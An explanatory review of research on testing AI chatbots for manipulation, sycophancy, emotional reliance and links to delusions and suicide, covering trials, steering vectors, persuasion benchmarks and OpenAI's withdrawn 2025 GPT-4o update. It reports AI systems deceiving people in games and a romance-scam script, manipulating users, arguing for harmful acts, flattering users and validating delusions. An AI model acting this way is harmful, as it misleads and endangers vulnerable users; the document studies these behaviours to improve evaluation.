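The incentive affects only players who suspect that they are talking to an AI, which matters for interpreting the result. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* reports that current models can pass as a person in a short conversation. Many players in the institute's games may have shared their secret because they thought their partner was human. In that case, the AI succeeded mainly by passing as a person rather than by overcoming resistance. Telling a random subset of players that their partner was an AI would separate these two explanations.

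Skill at one kind of deception doesn't guarantee skill at another. The Center for Autonomy at UT Austin's *Study Shows Strategic Weakness in AI During Deception Games* (2025) describes tests with The Chameleon, a board game in which one player has to work out a secret word from the others' clues. AI players in that role guessed the word about 87 per cent of the time, but they often revealed too much when they had to protect the word. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may be better at keeping secrets.

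*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that resembled a real scam more closely than a single game does, because contact lasted seven days. Its 22 participants exchanged messages with two partners, one human and one AI, who followed the same romance scam script. They came to trust the AI more than the human. Once they learned that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 could say which, but some had explained away the signs at the time. One participant briefly suspected the AI, but it regained their trust and built a close emotional connection with them. With so few participants, the result is only suggestive.

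### Does manipulation spread from one user to another?

If people pass on what a manipulative chatbot has told them, trials that study one person at a time will underestimate the harm. The academic study *When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, October 2026) reports that the effects do spread.

Each of the study's 120 participants completed 12 tasks in a session of about 40 minutes. Some of the AI's answers were neutral. Others cited experts, created urgency, said that most people agreed, or appealed to the common good. The researchers combined compliance, changes in trust and emotional reaction into a score between 0 and 1. Neutral answers scored 0.22 on average, and answers that cited experts scored 0.58, the highest of any type. Because the score combines three measures, it doesn't show how many more people followed the AI's suggestion.

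The statistics also have problems. Asif and colleagues give an effect size (partial η², roughly the share of the remaining variation that the type of answer explains) of 0.41. But the F value and degrees of freedom that they report for the same test imply a much smaller one:

partial η² = (28.41 × 4) ÷ (28.41 × 4 + 476) ≈ 0.19

The paper also gives two different correlations, 0.71 and 0.90, between the strength of the manipulation and the score. The finding that pressure changed people's responses is plausible, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

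The evidence for social spread is weaker. After their own tasks, participants read and commented on anonymous excerpts in which earlier participants explained their decisions. The researchers fitted a neural network to the data and used its internal weights to estimate how much people influenced one another. The average estimate was 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, networks of this type usually produce positive weights whether or not anyone has influenced anyone else. Evidence of influence would be a change in readers' decisions compared with those of a control group.

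The study can't show that manipulation reaches people who never talked to the AI, because every participant received manipulative answers from it directly, in addition to any answers they saw from other users. A better test would recruit people with no such contact and randomly assign them to read explanations from users of either a manipulative or a neutral chatbot.

Similar doubts apply to the finding that effects lasted a week. Answers that invoked authority had a persistence score of 0.61 after a week, but neutral answers also scored 0.32. Each person also received several kinds of answer in one sitting, so a later change in trust is hard to trace to any one of them.

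### The ethical limit on manipulation trials

Akbulut and colleagues say they measured outcomes well below the "significant harm" in Article 5 mainly because of the rule against seriously harming volunteers. They also argue that small harms to individuals could add up to a large one for society. Their participants risked a bonus of a few dollars at most.

Such mild substitutes for harm could overstate or understate the danger, and it is hard to know which. Someone who stakes $1 on a chatbot's advice might talk to a relative before moving their savings, so the trial would overstate the danger. But it could also understate it, because online volunteers in a short conversation are not the people most at risk. A recently widowed man with debts might be much easier to manipulate, and an ethics committee would be unlikely to let researchers test him for that reason.

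Deeply held beliefs raise the same problem. King writes that Google DeepMind is still working out how to test them ethically, since people may be more open to influence on such beliefs. The conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues avoided part of this problem by moving people towards accurate beliefs, but they mostly measured how well evidence changes minds rather than how well manipulation does.

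Ethical rules also make it hard to find out how long manipulation lasts. Google DeepMind's participants had to watch a video, read an explanation and pass a quiz about the deception as soon as the experiment ended. This debriefing protects them, but it also prevents researchers from testing whether the false impression would have faded by itself over the following months. Evidence of serious or lasting harm must therefore come mainly from complaints, court cases and usage records after a product's release.

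## How are emotional reliance and other slow effects tested?

Emotional reliance develops through repeated use, so researchers test for it by having people talk to a chatbot for weeks and comparing them with people who use a different version or none. In the largest trial, a month with a chatbot that behaved like a friend made people want more AI companionship, but they were no less lonely or depressed than people who used a more distant chatbot. Trials of this size can't show whether chatbots cause delusions or suicide, because these are too rare among a few thousand volunteers. All of these trials were voluntary research by universities, OpenAI or the AI Security Institute.

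### Why one conversation is not enough

A tester can't see in a single sitting whether someone keeps going back to a chatbot, finds it hard to stop, or lets other relationships lapse.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by the AI Security Institute in which 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 76 per cent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, but their well-being was no different from the control group's. Because participants had only one conversation, the trial can't show whether they would have come to need the chatbot's advice.

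Longer trials usually set a schedule, such as five minutes a day, so that everyone uses the system for a similar amount of time. But when volunteers are paid for each session, their attendance doesn't show whether they would have come back by choice. Researchers therefore also ask them directly about attachment or watch what they do when the schedule ends.

Researchers measure well-being with validated scales, questionnaires that earlier research has checked for consistency and for agreement with other measures. The UCLA scale measures how lonely people feel, and the Lubben scale measures their contact with family and friends. A trial needs both, because someone can see plenty of people and still feel lonely. There are fewer established scales for attachment to a chatbot, so researchers often adapt questions about human relationships.

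The choice of comparison group matters here, as it does in persuasion trials. Comparing chatbot users with people who have no chatbot measures the effect of using one at all. If the comparison group uses a less friendly chatbot instead, the trial measures only the effect of friendliness, and both groups could be getting worse without the comparison showing it.

Researchers also have to track who drops out. Suppose 80 people in a group of 100 score 40 on a loneliness scale and the other 20 score 70, which makes the average 46. If the 20 loneliest people leave, the average falls to 40 although nobody has become less lonely. The comparison between groups may still be valid if the same thing happens in every group, but if it happens in only one, it can create a false effect or hide a real one.

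### Setting the strength of relationship-seeking

Researchers from the University of Oxford, the AI Security Institute and other institutions ran trials with 3,534 British adults, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). Of these, 2,028 signed up to talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The other 1,506 had one session and answered questions again about a month later.

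The researchers wanted to vary relationship-seeking as a drug trial varies a dose, and they did so with a steering vector. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one layer while the model is working:

new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

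The multiplier λ sets the strength. At zero the model behaves as usual, positive values make it more relationship-seeking, and negative values make it more detached.

Kirk and colleagues trained the vector on about 16,000 examples that paired a relationship-seeking reply with a detached one. They adjusted it until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made detached replies more likely. They did not change the underlying model, a large version of Meta's Llama. They randomly assigned participants one of five vector strengths: −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1. At +1, the chatbot joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had experiences of its own.

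Written instructions to be warm or cold would have been simpler than steering, but users can override them. When the researchers made requests such as "act more like a tool", the behaviour of models with written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, compared with less than 0.25 points for the steered model.

The study also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British policy, and to use a chatbot that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. Of those who began the daily conversations, 91 per cent reached the final session, and dropout did not differ between the versions.

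### Wanting more and liking less

The table compares people who had a relationship-seeking chatbot (λ above zero) with people who had a detached one (λ below zero). The first six rows use scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Difference | Clear of chance? |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 points | Yes |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 points | Yes |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 points | No |
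| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 points | Yes |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 points | Yes |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.83 points | Yes |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 standard deviations | No |
| Social health after a month | +0.04 standard deviations | No |

Kirk and colleagues report the rise in intention as 5.83 percentage points, which is the average movement along a scale from "I will never do this" to "I will certainly do this", not the share of people who changed their minds. Among people who had talked to the chatbot only once, the difference a month later was 1.3 points, which could be due to chance, so a test with one conversation would have missed the effect.

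The effect was largest at a moderate strength of +0.5. People found the most intense version less appealing than the moderate one and became less attached to it, so a test that compared only the two extremes would have understated the effect. When the researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on the same behaviour, the median 2025 model matched a strength of about 0.28, and newer models tended to score higher. Making a typical 2025 model somewhat friendlier would therefore have moved it closer to the strength with the largest effect.

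Psychologists distinguish liking an experience from wanting more of it. The two usually go together, but a gambler may want to keep playing long after it has stopped being fun. People rated the relationship-seeking chatbot 11 points more engaging than the detached one in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Meanwhile, sadness at the end of each week's conversations grew, and grew faster among people with a relationship-seeking chatbot.

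About 23 per cent of participants showed this split individually, liking the chatbot less over time but feeling sadder when the conversations ended. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who had a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a detached one, one more person showed the pattern. The figure was one in 11 when people who discussed personal matters with a relationship-seeking chatbot were compared with people who discussed politics with a detached one. The researchers call the pattern a signal of dependency, but it is far from a diagnosis. They sorted people by whether each rating rose or fell, so small changes in both could put someone in this group.

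The measure of wanting has other weaknesses. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when everyone was about to lose the chatbot, and people who say they intend to download a companion app may not do so. The researchers included one test of behaviour at the end, when they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either leave at once or spend unpaid time saying goodbye. About 44 per cent said goodbye, but people with relationship-seeking chatbots were not clearly more likely to do so than people with detached ones.

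Steering also raised the model's sycophancy score on a separate benchmark, from 37 per cent at a strength of −1.5 to 89 per cent at +1.5. Some of the effects attributed to relationship-seeking in the trial may therefore come from sycophancy.

The researchers measured emotional and social health by combining questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social contact. The lack of benefit is one of the firmer results, because the estimate for emotional health was precise enough to make an average gain or loss of more than 0.05 standard deviations unlikely. People felt slightly better right after talking to a relationship-seeking chatbot, but this effect shrank over the month.

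These results compare one chatbot with another. The only group with almost no contact was the single-session group, and people weren't randomly assigned to the studies. The trial therefore doesn't reliably show whether a month with any of these chatbots was better or worse than a month without one.

### The OpenAI and MIT Media Lab study

An earlier trial has the same gap. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025), researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or free conversation.

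On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes, since the study had no comparison group that went without a chatbot.

In the result most relevant to reliance, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it. The trial adjusted for people's starting scores but did not randomise the amount of use. Someone whose relationship broke down in the second week, for example, might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more, without either causing the other. Participants averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a companion for hours.

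Among people with equal daily use, those with a voice chatbot were less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. But the voices led people to talk for longer, and longer use was associated with worse outcomes. Comparing people with equal use therefore leaves out any harm that a voice causes by keeping them talking.

The effect of conversation topic depended on what was measured. In the MIT trial, personal conversation was associated with slightly more loneliness but less emotional dependence than free conversation. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, analysed the same 28 days and found that people's preferences about whom to talk to shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. In the British trial, people who discussed personal matters relied on the chatbot more than people who discussed politics.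 Tests that each used only one of these measures could therefore reach opposite conclusions.

### Trials in which some people go without AI

Later trials have been smaller or shorter than the British one, but some have included people who did not use a chatbot. The eight-week American trial of covert political argument was longer and larger than the British one, which shows that studies of that length and size are practical, but its main outcome was political opinion.

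In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked the main services. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. The two-week group also met more people in person, but their mood and general well-being did not clearly change.

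Few participants used ChatGPT mainly for company; for 84 per cent, the most frequent use was productivity. Some said they had asked family or colleagues for help they would otherwise have got from AI, such as a recipe. If that explains the result, an assistant can reduce contact between people without acting like a companion, and a test that measured only emotional language would not detect this effect.

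The effect is small, and the design has weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, so they may have expected a break from AI to do them good. Those who gave up AI for two weeks could earn an $80 bonus, while the others could earn less than $6. That may be why 26 per cent of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14 per cent of the two-week group. Zhao and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for the dropout, but this can't account for differences that nobody measured.

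In a three-week trial, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*) assigned 1,364 American adults to discuss personal dilemmas with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to use no chatbot. Those with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. They did not spend less time with other people, and their emotional well-being was no different. The satisfaction comparison is between two chatbots because the group without one completed only the first and last surveys.

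### Evidence that chatbots help

In some experiments, chatbots relieved loneliness. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* is mostly about risks, but it reports a study by De Freitas and colleagues in which talking to an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person. Feeling heard seemed to explain much of the relief. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) also cites evidence that structured mental health programmes with AI reduce anxiety, especially among people who are lonelier or have less support.

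Temporary relief matters to someone with nobody to call at night, but it doesn't show that they will be less lonely in a month. A small rise in attachment also doesn't show that they will be worse off. Long-term evidence of benefit or harm calls for the same caution.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. The two groups did not differ overall in loneliness or in their relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. A trial this small could easily miss a modest effect, but the word games are a useful comparison because they show how much of a habit people form with any pleasant daily activity.

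As in persuasion trials, the average effect can also hide differences between people. Chatting with an AI might help a widower with no family nearby but harm a student who skips parties to do it. Researchers could reliably detect such differences only by running a large trial and choosing in advance which groups to compare.

Evidence covering a year comes from surveys, not trials. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. People whose use stayed more intense reported lower well-being, and spending less time with others in person seemed to account for most of the link. But the second survey measured chatbot use, time with others and well-being at the same time, so it can't show which changed first. Nearly two-thirds of the original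 group also didn't take the second survey, and they may have fared better or worse than those who did.

### What is known about delusions and suicide

The most alarming reports concern people who developed delusions or killed themselves after long conversations with a chatbot. The evidence consists of case reports, lawsuits, usage statistics and a few controlled studies that were not designed to measure such outcomes.

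Case reports describe single patients in detail. Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, describes a 13-year-old girl who came to hospital hearing voices and having delusions of grandeur. Her parents had found thousands of messages from the previous three months, in which a chatbot suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever and had not been sleeping, either of which could have contributed to her confusion. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, report on a man in his 30s whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. They attribute the episode itself to substance use.

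Illness can also come before heavy chatbot use. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who already believed that online media were sending him coded messages when doctors first assessed him. The report describes his evenings alone with a chatbot after covering his diagnosis and first weeks of treatment. The chatbot may have made his recovery harder without causing his illness.

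Doctors or parents read the messages in these cases, so the reports establish that chatbots have agreed with delusions. The reports can't show how often this happens or whether the patient would have become ill anyway. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, notes that "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis and that the reports cannot show that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

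Some such cases would occur even if chatbots were harmless. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and 1 in 10,000 people has a psychotic episode in a given month for unrelated reasons. About 10,000 users would have one every month, and some would have discussed their delusions with the chatbot beforehand.

Chatbots could plausibly add to that number. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's existing vulnerability and heavy use combine with the chatbot's sycophancy and factual errors. If a user believes a newsreader is sending secret messages, a sycophantic chatbot might help work out what they mean, where a friend might question the belief. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that the danger builds up over days or weeks, so testers should follow how a conversation develops instead of judging single replies. Testers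 can do this with simulated patients without putting anyone at risk, but simulated patients can't become ill, so these tests can't directly show whether a chatbot would make a real person ill.

Lawsuits are another kind of evidence. Families have sued chatbot companies after the deaths of young users. Ibrahim and colleagues cite one such case, which claims that Character.AI is responsible for a teenager's suicide. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over messages and internal documents that no researcher could obtain. But the initial complaint is one side's account, and families sue over the worst outcomes, so the number of lawsuits is a poor measure of the risk to an average user. Courts also decide who is liable for a particular death, which doesn't require estimating how much chatbots change the suicide rate.

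Usage statistics can show how many users are in distress, but not how many of them the chatbot harmed. Surveys have the same problem. Ibrahim and colleagues note that some surveys link frequent personal conversations with AI to anxiety and depression, but it is unclear which causes which.

Controlled studies could settle the question of cause, but researchers design them to keep volunteers safe. Luettgau and colleagues avoided the intensive or crisis-related use that causes most concern. They also had software check every reply and replace harmful ones before anyone saw them. Without this filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one potentially harmful reply. The filter was the right choice ethically, but it removed the replies that a study of severe harm would need to examine.

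### Why a trial before release cannot find rare harm

Even without the ethical problem, a trial would need far too many people. Suppose that a severe outcome occurs in 1 of 10,000 users a month, and that a new chatbot doubles the rate to 2 in 10,000. The formula for comparing averages has a counterpart for comparing two proportions, p₁ and p₂:

n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

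With p₁ = 0.0001 and p₂ = 0.0002, this gives:

n = 7.84 × 0.00029995 ÷ 0.00000001 ≈ 235,000 people per group

The trial would need about 470,000 people in total, more than 200 times as many as signed up for the month of daily conversations in Britain. Even then, one group would have only about 24 expected cases and the other about 47. For a chatbot with 100 million users, the same doubling would mean 10,000 extra cases a month.

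A longer trial or a group at higher risk would bring the number down:

| Who takes part, and for how long | Usual risk | Doubled risk | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users, 1 month | 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 |
| Ordinary users, 6 months | 6 in 10,000 | 12 in 10,000 | 39,000 |
| Ordinary users, 1 year | 12 in 10,000 | 24 in 10,000 | 20,000 |
| People at very high risk, 1 month | 1 in 100 | 2 in 100 | 2,300 |

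The middle rows are based on a constant monthly risk. In a year-long trial with 40,000 people, the model being tested would probably be replaced before the trial ended. A one-month trial with 4,600 people at very high risk would be small enough to run, but few ethics committees would let researchers give suicidal patients a chatbot to see whether more of them came to harm.

Dropouts would be a bigger problem than in an ordinary trial. If only 1 per cent of a group of 235,000 dropped out, the researchers would lose track of 2,350 people while looking for a difference of about 24 cases. People in a crisis are probably among the most likely to stop answering surveys.

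A small trial with no severe outcomes offers only weak reassurance. If none of 2,000 people has a severe outcome, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 ÷ 2,000, or 15 in 10,000. Trials before release can look for milder, more common warning signs, such as lost sleep or withdrawal from friends, but researchers must first show that these signs predict the severe outcome.

### What monitoring after release can add

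A popular chatbot has enough daily users for such a trial. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users in early 2025, so 235,000 people would have been about 0.06 per cent of them.

In that study, which accompanied the MIT trial, OpenAI ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations from its own records to look for signs such as loneliness, affection and dependence, without anyone reading the conversations. It compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's voice mode with a group of the heaviest users, built by adding each day's top 1,000 to the group. Most conversations were neutral or practical, and a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. An average over all users would have hidden these people, as would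 a trial that happened to recruit only a few of them.

OpenAI also surveyed more than 4,000 users through a pop-up, which they could choose not to answer. People who love the product might be more likely to reply than people who are ashamed of relying on it. The classifiers don't depend on who chooses to reply, but they make mistakes. When a condition is rare, as with suicidal thoughts, most of the cases that even a good classifier flags are false alarms.

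The company's records also don't show what happens to users outside the service. If a user goes into hospital or dies, the company sees only an inactive account, as it would if the user had lost interest. To count severe outcomes, researchers would have to link usage to medical records with users' consent, or ask doctors to record chatbot use and report suspected harm, as they do with the side effects of medicines. Such reports can reveal a danger nobody thought to test for, but their number also rises whenever the subject is in the news.

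The hardest problem is still confounding, which occurs when something else affects both chatbot use and the outcome. Researchers can compare heavy and light users who are the same age and were equally lonely beforehand, but they can't match them on events missing from the data, such as a divorce. Following each person over time removes the effect of stable differences such as shyness, but not of a job loss that makes someone both depressed and more talkative with the chatbot in the same week. A sudden change for all users, such as an update that makes a chatbot warmer, allows a clearer before-and-after comparison, unless it coincides with exam season or a change in the company's counting method.

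A company could avoid most of this by releasing an update to a random half of its users first. With millions of people in each half, researchers could detect a difference in even a rare outcome if they had the medical data to count it. The method would be defensible only if the company had good reason to think both versions were safe, and users would need to know about the research. It would also compare only the old version with the new one, so it would miss any harm that both caused equally.

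## Can automated tests replace trials with people?

Automated tests can replace trials with people for some questions, such as whether a model will argue for joining a terrorist group or tell a lonely user to avoid friends. They can't show whether the argument convinces anyone or whether the user ends up more alone. All the tests in this section are voluntary. Some are research by the AI Security Institute or outside groups, and others are checks companies run on their own models.

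### Five methods, in order of cost

Gausen ranks the main ways of testing for influence, roughly from the simplest and cheapest to the most demanding.

| Method | What goes in | What testers score | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal benchmark | A fixed list of requests to influence someone | The share the model refuses | What the model does later in a conversation, or when nobody asks it outright |
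| Conversation with a simulated user | A language model playing a person with set opinions or problems | How often the tested model shows a behaviour, and when it starts | How a real person would react |
| Expert red teaming | Specialists who try to provoke the behaviour | Whether they succeed, and how | How often ordinary users would meet it |
| Usage data | Logs of real conversations after release | The share with signs of harm | Whether the chatbot caused the harm |
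| Randomised trial | Volunteers assigned by chance to different conditions | Changes in their beliefs, feelings or actions | Rare harms, and harms too serious to risk |

A refusal benchmark might test whether a model will write a message to frighten an elderly relative into changing her will. A simulated user can repeat the request, which can reveal that a model refuses at first but complies on the fourth try. Red teamers can invent unscripted tactics, but if they fail, the model may be safe or they may have missed a tactic that works.

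OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), for example, estimates from ChatGPT's logs that about 0.15 per cent of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

Gausen finds that refusal benchmarks and simulated conversations are the most common methods, because testers can run them regularly. She regards randomised trials as the gold standard for measuring how influence affects people.

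### A test of whether models will try to persuade

Researchers cannot ethically expose volunteers to a model's best case for terrorism. The research organisation FAR.AI therefore built the Attempt to Persuade Eval, which measures only whether a model tries to persuade, regardless of whether it succeeds. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) describes the test.

It uses 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial views, conspiracy theories, undermining human control of AI, and clearly harmful acts. "Cake is better than pie" is a harmless opinion, and a call to abduct people for ransom is a harmful act. For each statement, the test runs as follows:

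1. The tested model receives instructions to persuade a user that the statement is right.
2. A second model, GPT-4o, plays the user. Its instructions set its belief in the statement between 0 and 20 out of 100, so it starts out opposed, and it opens by explaining why.
3. The tested model replies, and the two continue for three rounds.
4. A judge model, also GPT-4o, reads the conversation and labels each of the tested model's replies as an attempt to persuade or not. A smaller model picks out refusals.

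The score is the share of replies that are attempts, and the main results use the first reply. A reply can be neither an attempt nor a refusal. When one model had to argue for posing as a teenager to exploit minors, it instead described how police use fake profiles to catch offenders, and the judge labelled this as no attempt.

Every model argued for the harmless statements. On the clearly harmful ones, GPT-4o attempted persuasion in 59 of 100 cases, but it refused every time the researchers asked for direct help with the same acts. Its training to refuse dangerous requests had not carried over to persuading someone else to do something dangerous. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted persuasion in about 30 per cent of the harmful cases, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused nearly all of them. The researchers also fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o to remove its safeguards, and the copy almost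 never refused.

### Two models improved and one got worse

After FAR.AI told Google about its results, Google began work on a fix. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) reports that a later version of Gemini 2.5 was more than 50 percentage points less likely to attempt persuasion on extreme topics than earlier versions.

The improvement did not last. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026) reports the same team's retest with newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 made almost no attempts to persuade on clearly harmful topics. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, compared with 35 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three companies have released newer models since, so the scores are better evidence of how much this behaviour can change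 between versions than of how current products behave. That is a good reason to test every version, which is practical only if the test is cheap.

Gemini 3 Pro's score also depended on its reasoning setting. It made attempts in about 90 per cent of harmful cases at the low setting and about 25 per cent at the high setting. The other two models stayed near zero at both. A tester who used only the high setting would have greatly underestimated how often Gemini 3 Pro made attempts at the low one.

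Google also found in its own tests that Gemini 3 Pro was more inclined to manipulate than earlier models, but it found no evidence that the model was better at manipulating people. Kowal and colleagues point out that the odds of changing people's beliefs roughly doubled in Google's results, though there were too few participants to rule out chance. The FAR.AI test can't settle that disagreement because willingness to persuade doesn't predict success, but a larger trial with people could.

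### Simulated patients

In *Stress Testing Chatbots to Make Them Safe* (2026), the psychiatrist Frances interviews two software specialists, Monperrus and Stenqvist, who propose building simulated patients from clinical descriptions of psychosis, suicide risk, eating disorders and isolation.

Monperrus and Stenqvist worry that a chatbot can do harm without using any forbidden words. If a user says that nobody cares about them, a good therapist acknowledges the feeling and asks what makes them think so. If a chatbot agrees that nobody understands them and adds that it is always there, it confirms the thought as well as the feeling. The researchers want to count how often a chatbot does this, using scoring rules that clinicians design, and to continue the conversations for 20, 50 or 100 exchanges to see whether its behaviour drifts. They had not yet checked with practitioners whether the simulated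 patients were realistic.

Chatbots seem to behave differently in long conversations. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, reviews independent tests and finds that chatbots often handle a single explicit message about suicide well but do worse when the signs emerge gradually. In one study it describes, an open model became less likely to invite the user to keep talking as the signs of suicide risk grew.

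Whether that counts as a failure depends on who writes the scoring rules. A reply that gives a helpline number and closes the subject could pass a company's check for harmful content. But that study used criteria from clinicians who count an invitation to keep talking as part of a safe reply. Saltz and Leibowicz report that participants at a March 2026 workshop, including AI companies and clinicians, broadly agreed that it is not enough for companies to measure their own systems against their own rules.

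### How a user's phrasing changes the score

A test of sycophancy can give very different results depending on how its simulated users phrase things. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) started their AI Security Institute study, *Ask Don't Tell*, with 40 yes-or-no questions on which reasonable people might disagree, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They wrote ten more versions of each, including a plain statement and versions beginning "I believe that…" and "I am convinced that…", for a total of 440 prompts.

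GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each prompt ten times. Two judge models scored every answer from 0 to 3 on five signs of sycophancy, including flattery and avoiding disagreement, for a maximum total of 15.

Prompts worded as questions produced almost no sycophancy. Versions worded as statements scored 24 percentage points higher for sycophancy, and the score rose further as the user sounded more certain. Telling the model to turn the user's statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic.

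A developer that tested its model only with questions could therefore report a very low score without changing the model. The median score across all versions was also low, at 1 out of 15. The prompts were single messages written by a language model, so it is uncertain whether phrasing matters as much in long conversations with people.

### The GPT-4o update that passed its checks

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. Besides flattering people, the update validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

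According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had used several kinds of check before the release:

- Automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and of personality and general usefulness, looked good.
- Safety tests, which were the ones that could block a release, concentrated on harm by malicious users, with some questions on subjects such as suicide and health.
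- In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares them with users of the old one, people seemed to like the update.
- Expert testers who talked to the model noticed a change in its tone and style, and some said that it felt slightly off.

None of the checks required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance and models that mirror the user, but had not made this work part of the release process. OpenAI released the model because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), a software developer, thought the biggest mistake was to trust the automated tests and the A/B test over the human testers.

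Like a trial with people, the A/B test had real users and a comparison group. It failed because it measured approval, through ratings, preferences and usage. Approval is a poor measure of sycophancy. In experiments by Cheng (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality and were more willing to use the model again. OpenAI had also begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training the update, so a test based partly on the same kind of rating was unlikely to reveal whether training had made the model too eager to please.

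Even a cheap automated test might have caught the problem if it had measured sycophancy, so the episode is a stronger argument for measuring the right outcome than for always testing with people.

### What OpenAI tests now

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies, such as psychosis and mania, to the standard safety tests for future models. The reliance test used a language model to check whether ChatGPT's replies in more than 1,000 difficult conversations broke OpenAI's rules against encouraging unhealthy dependence. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that the share of acceptable replies rose from 51 per cent for the August version of GPT-5 to 98 per cent for the October version.

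By August 2026 OpenAI was also using simulated users that respond to what the model writes and try to draw out bad replies. Its system card *GPT-5.6* (2026), which describes the model's safety tests, compares GPT-5.6 Sol with the model it replaced in ChatGPT.

| Subject | Acceptable replies, previous model | Acceptable replies, GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| Emotional reliance | 98.9% | 96.1% |
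| Self-harm | 96.7% | 90.1% |

Only the fall on self-harm was statistically significant, with the share of unacceptable replies in the simulations tripling from 3.3 to 9.9 per cent. Yet when OpenAI tried the model with real users, it saw no increase in bad replies on any of the three subjects. It released the model and said it would investigate the difference.

The simulated users may have been harder to handle than most real ones, since OpenAI designed them to be. But real cases are also so rare that an online experiment could miss a change in the model's replies. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.05 per cent of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that rate, an experiment with 100,000 messages would include about 50 of them. If bad replies to these rose from 3.3 to 9.9 per cent, the number of bad replies would rise from about two to five, which could easily be due to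 chance. OpenAI does not give the size of its experiment in the system card.

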